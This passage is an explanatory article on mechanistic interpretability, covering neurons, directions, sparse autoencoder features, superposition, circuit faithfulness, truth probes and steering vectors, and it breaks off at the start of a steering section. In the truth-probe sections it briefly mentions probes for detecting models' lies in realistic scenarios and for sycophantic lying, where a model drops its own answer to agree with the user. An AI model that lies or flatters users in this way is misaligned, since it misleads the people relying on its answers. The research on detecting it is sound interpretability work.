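# How the Choice of Unit Shapes What Interpretability Finds in Neural Networks

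## What a unit of representation is

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another using a very large set of adjustable values called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them repeatedly until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers therefore know how the network learned but very little about what it learned, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies the computation between input and output.

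A unit of representation is whatever a method treats as one part of the network to measure, label or change. Researchers mostly work with five kinds: single neurons; directions in the space of a network's internal states; features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns from those states; pieces of the weights; and sentences that a language model writes when given an internal state as input. Each kind rests on an assumption about how networks store and use information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat the chosen unit as a hypothesis. For example, promising results from a method that studies neurons don't prove that the network organises the behaviour by neurons.

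### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand or more numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. One block, attention, carries information between positions in the text. For each token, it scores that token and the ones before it, then adds a mixture of the information at those positions to the token's vector, weighted by the scores. The vector for the word "it" can then pick up information about the noun that "it" refers to.

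The other block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, handles each position on its own. Given a vector h, it computes

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps h to a vector with many more coordinates. The nonlinear function σ then acts on each coordinate separately, and W₂ maps the result back to the original number of coordinates. The terms b₁ and b₂ are constants. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The neurons are the coordinates of the vector σ produces.

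Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in. If h enters a layer, then (leaving out a rescaling step) the vector that comes out is

h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

The vector at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier blocks have added to it. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token.

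A network's weights stay the same once training ends. An activation is the vector of numbers the network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes a particular input, so it changes with the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the weights and the nonlinear functions implement the network's mechanisms, while activations are what passes through them. A researcher who has split the activations into units therefore still has to work out how the mechanisms act on them.

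### What a unit has to do

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. A unit is useful in this cycle only if researchers can measure it, label it and intervene on it.

Neurons are the easiest units to measure because the network already computes their values. A direction is usually measured by projection, which multiplies the activation and the direction coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, but researchers have to find the direction first. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that units which do not line up with neurons require an extra module on top of the original network, such as a classifier or an autoencoder. That module can also make mistakes.

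A label describes what a unit represents. Researchers can split the network into parts and then work out what role each part plays, or they can choose a concept, such as "French text", and look for a part that corresponds to it. Starting from a concept makes labelling trivial, but the search can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for.

An intervention changes an internal quantity so that the researcher can observe how the output changes. Mueller and colleagues write the effect of a unit z on some measure m of the output, for an input x, as

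m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here z₁ is the value that z takes when the network runs undisturbed, and z₂ is a value that the researcher forces on it, often zero or a value from another input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a model's refusal of harmful requests to illustrate what each kind of evidence supports. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may conclude only that refusal is decodable there. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer has a causal effect under the conditions of the test, but this does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism. Hu and colleagues report from experiments on attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, that later components can partly make up for a disabled head. The measured effect therefore mixes the head's contribution with the response of everything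 downstream.

Researchers also judge a whole set of units by reconstruction. They add up the units in the measured amounts and compare the sum with the original. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, score the recovery of each feature's value in a similar way, as one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

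Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the original model computes, is harder to establish. If a researcher replaces an activation with its reconstruction and the model behaves as before, the reconstruction works as a substitute, but it can produce the same output through a different computation. Shi and colleagues reserve "mechanistic faithfulness" for explanations that correctly predict the results of changes they were not fitted to.

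### Axes and overlapping directions

The neuron is the obvious unit to try, but the main difficulty is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

One explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small networks trained on artificial data. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like faint activity in the features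 that overlap with it. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features are rarely active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of the interference. Shi and colleagues accordingly define superposition as overlap between feature directions that still lets a single decoding procedure recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance.

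Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because neurons can also be polysemantic when features simply don't line up with the neuron axes. Shi and colleagues consider two features that each lie along the axis of a different neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and the network loses no information.

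Whether we have reason to expect features to line up with the coordinate axes depends on where in the network we look. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately, which makes those axes special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream should have no privileged basis, because every block reads from and writes to it through matrices. One could rotate the whole stream and adjust those matrices to compensate, and the model would still compute the same function.

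Training may give the residual stream preferred axes even though the architecture does not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that in a typical layer between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one, and the stream's coordinates no longer stood out. They tentatively suspect that the cause is Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately.

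### One activation, several descriptions

Two dimensions are enough to show how the choice of unit changes the description. Take a layer whose activations have just two coordinates, standing in for two neurons, and let it store three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use these vectors to store colours:

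- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

The figure 0.87 is half the square root of 3, rounded. If only green is active, at strength 2, the activation is twice the green vector, or (−1, 1.73).

A researcher who measures individual neurons gets −1 and 1.73, and neither number alone identifies green. A researcher who already knows the three directions can project the activation onto each one, which gives −1 for red, 2 for green and −1 for blue. The value for green is correct, and the other two are interference. A sparse non-negative code, which rebuilds the activation from as few directions as possible and allows no negative strengths, gives 0 for red, 2 for green and 0 for blue.

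Deleting the negative projections would have given the same answer, and Shi and colleagues point out that this shortcut is exact whenever a single feature is active. It fails when two are active. With red and green both at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the shortcut gives both colours half their true strength, while the sparse code still gives the correct values of 1, 1 and 0.

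The sparse code works because of its rules. The three vectors add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount doesn't change the activation. For example, strengths of 0, 2, 0 and 1, 3, 1 both rebuild (−1, 1.73). In the colour version, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a dark red and a medium salmon map to the same point. If at most two features may be active at once, each point has only one description, but the layer then cannot represent salmon or white.

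Sparsity can also lead to a different set of features. In the earlier example, when red and green are both active at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). Suppose this vector is added as a fourth entry to the dictionary (the list of available directions) and named yellow, because red and green light make yellow. The larger dictionary can describe the activation with one active feature instead of two. Both descriptions are exact, but a rule that rewards having few active features will select yellow. The same ambiguity arises in trained dictionaries, which have thousands of entries.

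The choice of unit also affects interventions. With green again at strength 2, subtracting the green feature leaves (0, 0), with no colour active. Setting the second neuron to zero leaves (−1, 0), which is the sum of the green and blue vectors. Someone who mistook that neuron for a green detector and switched it off to remove green would remove only half the green and would add blue.

Ambiguities like this lead Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, to doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They compare networks with living things, which biologists study as organs, cells or molecules depending on the question. They judge a decomposition by whether it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The colour example only partly supports their argument. It shows that exact reconstruction and sparsity can fail to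 determine which dictionary to use, but later layers might still provide grounds for choosing. If those layers responded to yellow as a single thing and never to red or green separately, that would be a good reason to prefer the dictionary that includes yellow.

### The word "feature" and the five units

The literature uses the word "feature", applied above to red, green and blue, for several different objects. Joshi and colleagues count four inside the network: individual neurons, directions, entries of a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit (a diagram of the parts that together produce a behaviour). Williams and colleagues point to a further confusion, between the part of the network that carries information and the property that information is about. For example, "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean a vector in the network or the bridge itself.

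Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They preferred the last definition but admitted it was slightly circular. Definitions still differ in how much they require. Barez and colleagues require a feature to causally affect behaviour, whereas Joshi and colleagues count any subspace as a feature and treat its meaning as a separate question. Many researchers now call a dictionary entry a "latent", which at least distinguishes it from the concept it may or may not match.

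The five units differ in what researchers extract them from and in how much a person must know beforehand.

| Unit | The object | Source | Must a human name the concept first? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer, after the nonlinearity | Activations | No | Concepts line up with the axes that the architecture singles out |
| Direction | A vector in activation space | Activations | Usually | A concept's strength varies along one line |
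| Sparse autoencoder feature (latent) | One entry of a large learned dictionary | Activations | No | Each activation is a sum of a few entries |
| Parameter component | One of several vectors that add up to the model's weights | Weights | No | The computation divides into mechanisms, and any one input needs only a few |
| Sentence about an activation | Text that a second model writes from the activation | Activations | Not for an open description; yes for a question about a particular concept | Words can express what the activation holds, and the second model draws them from the activation |

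## Individual neurons

Researchers have studied neurons in much the same way for over a decade. They run a large collection of texts or images through the network, record one neuron's activation on each, and pick out the inputs with the highest activations, called the neuron's top-activating examples. Someone then looks for what these examples have in common and writes a label, such as "plural nouns".

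The label is a hypothesis, and researchers can test it on inputs they did not use to write it. If the label is right, the neuron should be active on new inputs that fit it and inactive on the rest. If the network also uses the neuron as the label suggests, ablating the neuron (fixing its activation at zero or at its average) or amplifying it should change the output accordingly.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons, since even an old language model has hundreds of thousands of them. GPT-4 received text excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a label. A model given only the label then predicted the neuron's activations on other text, and the label's score depended on how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 but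 noted that GPT-4's labels were worse than human ones.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited these labels, treating each one as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts that fit the label and on no others. Even among the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons, precision was 0.64, meaning that neurons fired about two-thirds of the time when their labels implied they would. Interventions gave little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels implied.

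### Why a neuron's axis might matter

Studying neurons one by one assumes that the architecture's own coordinates carry meaning. This is plausible in the hidden layer of an MLP, which has a privileged basis. For example, if two coordinates hold the values (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation therefore changes what the layer computes. A network can benefit from aligning a feature with a neuron, because ReLU can then set that feature to zero without changing the others.

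Each neuron also has its own fixed effect on the rest of the model. Leaving out the constant term, an MLP's output is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the corresponding column of W₂. The activation sets how much of vᵢ the layer adds to the residual stream. Once the layer has added these vectors together, the coordinates of the sum no longer correspond to separate neurons, so the argument for neurons does not carry over to the residual stream.

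### Early tests on image networks

The first evidence went against neurons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that maximised

⟨φ(x), v⟩

where φ(x) is the vector of activations in a layer for image x, and the brackets denote projection onto v. If v is a coordinate axis, this gives the top-activating images for one neuron. They compared such axes with random directions, in a network that read handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an image classifier. Images that scored highly along a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a single neuron. They concluded that meaning probably resides in the whole space of activations and that individual neurons have no special claim to it.

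Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a score. They assembled images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts. For each unit in a layer, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then compared the marked regions M with the regions L that carried a given concept label:

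IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The score is the area that M and L share, divided by the area that either covers. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. After a random rotation of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, although it held exactly the same information and a later layer could undo the rotation. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the full rotation on AlexNets trained on two other datasets and again found a large drop.

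These results conflict, because rotating the layer should make no difference if random directions are as meaningful as neurons. Much of the conflict probably comes from what each study counted as success. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a few of the images that scored highest along each direction, whereas Bau and colleagues compared a unit's strongest responses across a whole dataset with a fixed list of concepts. A random direction can do well on the first, looser test if the network places similar images close together, because the highest-scoring images will then tend to be similar. The stricter test misses any concept that isn't on its list, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, but they used the same list before and after the rotation. Their result is the better evidence, and it indicates that neuron axes can be more meaningful than other directions.

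### The interpretability illusion

In language models, the pattern in a neuron's top-activating examples can change with the dataset, which is another reason to distrust them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an early transformer from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

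To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of the activations. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The top sentences from one collection therefore resemble one another, even if the direction means something else elsewhere or nothing at all. Some directions tracked a property, but often only within one collection. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's axis for 27% of the neuron–word pairs they tested. Only 7.4% of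 the pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces to represent a sentence, not units in the hidden layer of an MLP, so there was less reason to expect their axes to be special. The study gives strong reason to be wary of labelling any unit based on one dataset, but it provides little evidence about whether MLP neurons are better or worse than other directions.

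### Rating neurons against learned features

By 2024, many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained them on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models, and found that the resulting features mostly did not match individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

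Templeton and colleagues then inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand. The neurons seemed much harder to interpret and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus also wrote explanations for 100 neurons and 100 features and used them to predict activations on text it had not seen. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the features. When it rated how closely the text that activated each unit matched the unit's explanation, it again rated the features higher.

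This is good evidence that a typical feature is easier to label than a typical neuron. However, the raters judged randomly drawn units, and the comparison did not measure how many neurons or features are needed to explain a given model behavior.

### Subject–verb agreement in Llama

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used subject-verb agreement to compare units in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. For example, English speakers say "The secretaries near the cars have" but "The secretary near the cars has". The sentences followed four templates and came in pairs, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. The measure, m, was the model's raw score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

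For each kind of unit, they estimated how much every unit contributed to m, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

where m(none) is the value with every unit fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They also ran the reverse test, called completeness, in which they fixed the circuit's units and left the rest alone. A perfect circuit scores 0 on this test, because nothing outside it can do the job. They selected circuits on 300 pairs per template and evaluated them on 40 others.

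Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons measured the MLP's output, the vector that W₂ produces. Arora and colleagues measured the activations just before W₂ and found circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference. Each neuron can contribute to every coordinate of the output, so W₂ can spread a signal from one neuron over thousands of coordinates. They found a similar reduction in circuit size in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

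The method of ranking units also mattered. Ablating every neuron in turn would be slow, so researchers usually estimate a unit's contribution from a gradient:

contribution of v ≈ (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

x and x′ are the two sentences in a pair, and ∂m/∂v is the rate at which m changes with the unit's activation v. The estimate would be exact if the model were linear. Integrated Gradients, a common method, accounts for nonlinearity by averaging the gradient at several points between v(x′) and v(x). With this method, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

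Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which calculates the gradient as if the model's nonlinear operations were linear. For example, it holds the attention scores fixed at their values on the given sentence. RelP also halves the gradient where the model multiplies two signals that depend on the same input. For the function f(x) = x · x, the gradient times x is 2x², twice the function's value, so halving corrects the double counting. RelP needs only one backward pass through the model. Arora and colleagues used it only to choose the units, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

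With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching features from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. This count treats the same neuron at different positions in the sentence as separate neurons. Neurons also have the advantage of being exact, whereas an SAE circuit may need an extra term for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

Part of the earlier case against using neurons as the unit therefore came from measuring the wrong vector and ranking its coordinates with a noisy method. Correcting these errors does not change the ratings by Templeton and colleagues, who did examine MLP neurons. Both findings can be true, because a behaviour can depend on a small number of neurons that each serve several other functions.

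### What a small circuit leaves open

Some neurons in the agreement circuit have more than one meaning. Neurons in Llama's MLPs can take positive or negative values, and can respond to unrelated things with each sign. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 30 that is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another, in layer 19, is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to". Other neurons are more consistent, such as one in layer 17 whose positive values mark plural nouns in several languages.

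A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weaker connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. In their case studies of other tasks, including addition and a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these were active in every dataset and uninformative about the task.

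It is also unclear how well a task's circuit describes what happens on each example. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models, taking the top 10% of neurons each time. Neurons that appeared in the circuits of at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 78% or 89%, depending on the attribution method.

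The few recurring neurons were nevertheless specific to their task. Ablating them reduced accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating the neurons for other tasks did. For heads and blocks, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Arora and colleagues' circuits did work on new sentences, but this was an easier test of consistency because those sentences followed the same templates as the ones used to find the circuits.

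Li and Subramani found that the attribution method also affects which neurons are selected. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons selected by either of their two methods were selected by both. SAE features do not seem to solve these problems. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of features were only slightly more consistent across examples than circuits made of neurons, and about as specific.

### Training a model to have readable neurons

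Another approach is to change the network so that its neurons are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many coordinates. The constraint also gives the residual stream preferred axes, because rotating it would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

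Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string.

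Gao and colleagues ran a more demanding test on a circuit for closing nested lists. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. They had correctly predicted a failure they had not used to find the circuit, which is better evidence for their explanation than a plausible label.

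Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some neurons still have several meanings, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret many of the remaining nonzero weights individually, far more than in dense models. Sparse training can make neurons easier to interpret, but that doesn't mean neurons in ordinary models are already easy to interpret.

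### Groups of neurons

For models that already exist, researchers can look for neurons that tend to be active together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, recorded MLP activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z represents a group as a list of weights on the neurons. Y records how active each group is on each token. The method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, allows negative weights in Z but not in Y, so it rebuilds each activation only by adding groups together. Shafran and colleagues also set all but the largest weights in each group to zero.

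They labelled the groups with GPT-4o-mini, then generated sentences that fitted each label and neutral sentences that did not. More than 75% of the groups responded more strongly to the fitting sentences, a result comparable to that of SAEs trained on MLP outputs. In a second test, they amplified a group while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the labelled concept and how fluent it was. The groups scored higher than both SAE features and directions calculated by subtracting the average activation on text without a concept from the average on text with it. Each score came from a feature's best setting out of several, so it reflects performance after tuning.

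The groups suggest one reason why single neurons are hard to label. Groups for different weekdays share a core set of neurons, and each day also has its own neurons that promote it or suppress the alternatives. The combination of neurons distinguishes Monday from Friday, which a neuron in the shared core cannot do alone. Each such combination is a direction in the MLP's activation space, restricted to a few neuron axes.

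## Directions in activation space

Shafran and colleagues found groups of neurons, each of which is a direction, and labelled them afterwards. Most research on directions starts with a concept instead. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, then look for a vector that separates the two sets' activations. The vector doesn't have to line up with any axis, so the approach also works in the residual stream.

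### Three ways to find a direction

Suppose the concept is truth. A researcher gives a model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan", records the residual stream at the last token of each, and labels each activation according to whether its statement is true or false.

A linear probe is a classifier that learns one weight for each coordinate of the activation h. It computes

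p(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − μ)))

where w is the list of weights and μ is the average training activation. Logistic regression adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels, and w then serves as the direction. The probe has to be tested on activations it was not trained on, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions some direction will almost always split 1,000 activations into any two groups you like, even random ones.

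The difference of means requires no training:

s = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over examples with the concept, and μ⁻ is the average over examples without it. This method ignores how the activations spread around the two averages. A probe can give less weight to a noisy, irrelevant dimension, so w and s often differ even when they come from the same examples.

Distributed alignment search chooses a direction by its effect on the output. Take the phrases "The secretary near the cars" and "The secretaries near the cars", with activations h₁ and h₂. The researcher runs the model on the first phrase but replaces the part of h₁ that lies along a vector u, of length 1, with the corresponding part of h₂:

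h₁ → h₁ + (u·h₂ − u·h₁)u

If u encodes the subject's grammatical number, the model should now assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". The search adjusts u to make this happen as often as possible across many such pairs. If the concept needs several dimensions, a matrix R replaces u. Its rows are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and the swap becomes h₁ + Rᵀ(Rh₂ − Rh₁).

A successful swap does not prove that the model normally uses u. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is 0 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the verb, but it is 0 for both phrases. If u is the diagonal between the two axes, giving the singular phrase the plural phrase's component along u changes its activation from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The verb may then change, but only because the swap activated the second coordinate, which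 neither phrase does.

Each method needs a person to choose the concept and supply examples that differ in that concept. Using a single direction also assumes that one number measures the concept and that the same vector works in every context.

### Reading, using and controlling

The statement that a model "has a truth direction" can mean three things: that a researcher can read truth from the activations, that the model uses this information to produce its answers, or that changing the activation along the direction changes the answers as predicted. As in the refusal example, a probe's accuracy supports only the first. One test of use is to ablate the direction, by removing the part of the activation that lies along it. The usual test of control is steering, which adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

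h → h + λs

λ sets the strength of steering, and a negative λ steers in the opposite direction. Steering can succeed even if the model never normally uses s, because a large λ can produce activations that no real input would.

A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, both before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. He scored the probes and the models' answers with d′, which is roughly how many standard deviations separate the scores of the human and AI texts. On newspaper articles, the probes had a median d′ of 2.66, while the models' answers ranged from −1.30 to 0.60. A negative value means the model leaned more towards "AI" on the human texts. The values for the answers measure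 how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other, since many models gave nearly every text the same answer.

Simple word counts also separated the newspaper articles almost perfectly, and on short chat messages they beat the typical probe. The probes therefore show that the text contained the information and that the model retained it, but not that the model had inferred who wrote the text.

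Laubrock's second test, on the truth of negated statements, is harder to explain this way, because recognising a true statement requires factual knowledge. Probes classified statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models (models before post-training) did not reflect which statements were true. Post-training corrected those answers.

### How many directions does truth need?

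Language models may represent truth because doing so helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements. Distinguishing true statements from false ones helped the model predict the text, and it developed a linear separation between them. In real models, however, the number of directions that seem necessary to represent truth has depended on which statements researchers included.

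Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", can fail on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failure with two directions. In simplified form, their account is

h = h₀ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and h₀ is everything else in the activation. The general direction t_G always points towards truth, while t_P reverses when the sentence is negated. True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and negated ones differ along t_G − t_P. Someone who collects only affirmative statements will find the sum and has no way of knowing that it is a sum.

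The formula also predicts how badly the probe will fail. If the two directions are at right angles and have lengths g and q, a probe along t_G + t_P separates negated statements in proportion to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = g² − q²

The probe works if g is larger, tells us nothing if the two are equal, and gets the answers backwards if q is larger.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found a direction in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that ranked true and false statements mostly backwards when they were negated. He measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. The direction was fitted to affirmative statements and scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. Adding the affirmative and negated directions cancels t_P, and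 the resulting direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

*Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built on this account also worked outside simple sentences, detecting lies that a model told in 52 realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In reply to a reader, one of the authors conceded that t_G might itself be a combination of more basic features.

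Later work showed that the two-direction picture depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements misclassified almost all negated ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G was stronger, and the probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. This pattern matches what g² − q² predicts and suggests that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing.

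*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found instead that consistency across negation depends on the model and is higher in more capable models. It counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard because 0.5 is chance. Both explanations could still be right.

Truth probes can fail on counting as well as negation. Poulis and colleagues found that, even late in the model, probes trained on simple facts did poorly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations held part of the information, but the simple-fact direction did not capture it. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also made the best truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

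Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, widened the range of examples further. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked on the other four. They were close to chance, at about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had likewise found that training on more than 40 datasets helped truth probes generalise. So when a probe fails on new examples, the model may still have a general truth direction that the training examples were not varied enough to find.

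The general direction is also not unique. Ying and colleagues found one, removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each classified true and false statements well across domains. Steering with a general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering with directions specific to one domain made the model favour correct answers more. The direction that separates true from false statements across the most domains may therefore not be one the model uses when it answers.

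The angle between two directions is also a poor guide to whether they measure the same thing. Ying and colleagues tried to predict how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on another. The ordinary cosine between the two datasets' probes explained 56% of the variation. A version that takes account of how the activations vary explained 98%:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √((w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so this quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Unsurprisingly, probes with similar scores can stand in for each other. The ordinary cosine does worse because it weights all dimensions equally, including thousands along which the activations barely change.

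### Why steering is unreliable

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering effects varied widely across inputs. Datasets that produced highly variable effects in one model tended to do so in a second, so the variability came partly from the data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looked for the cause in the activations.

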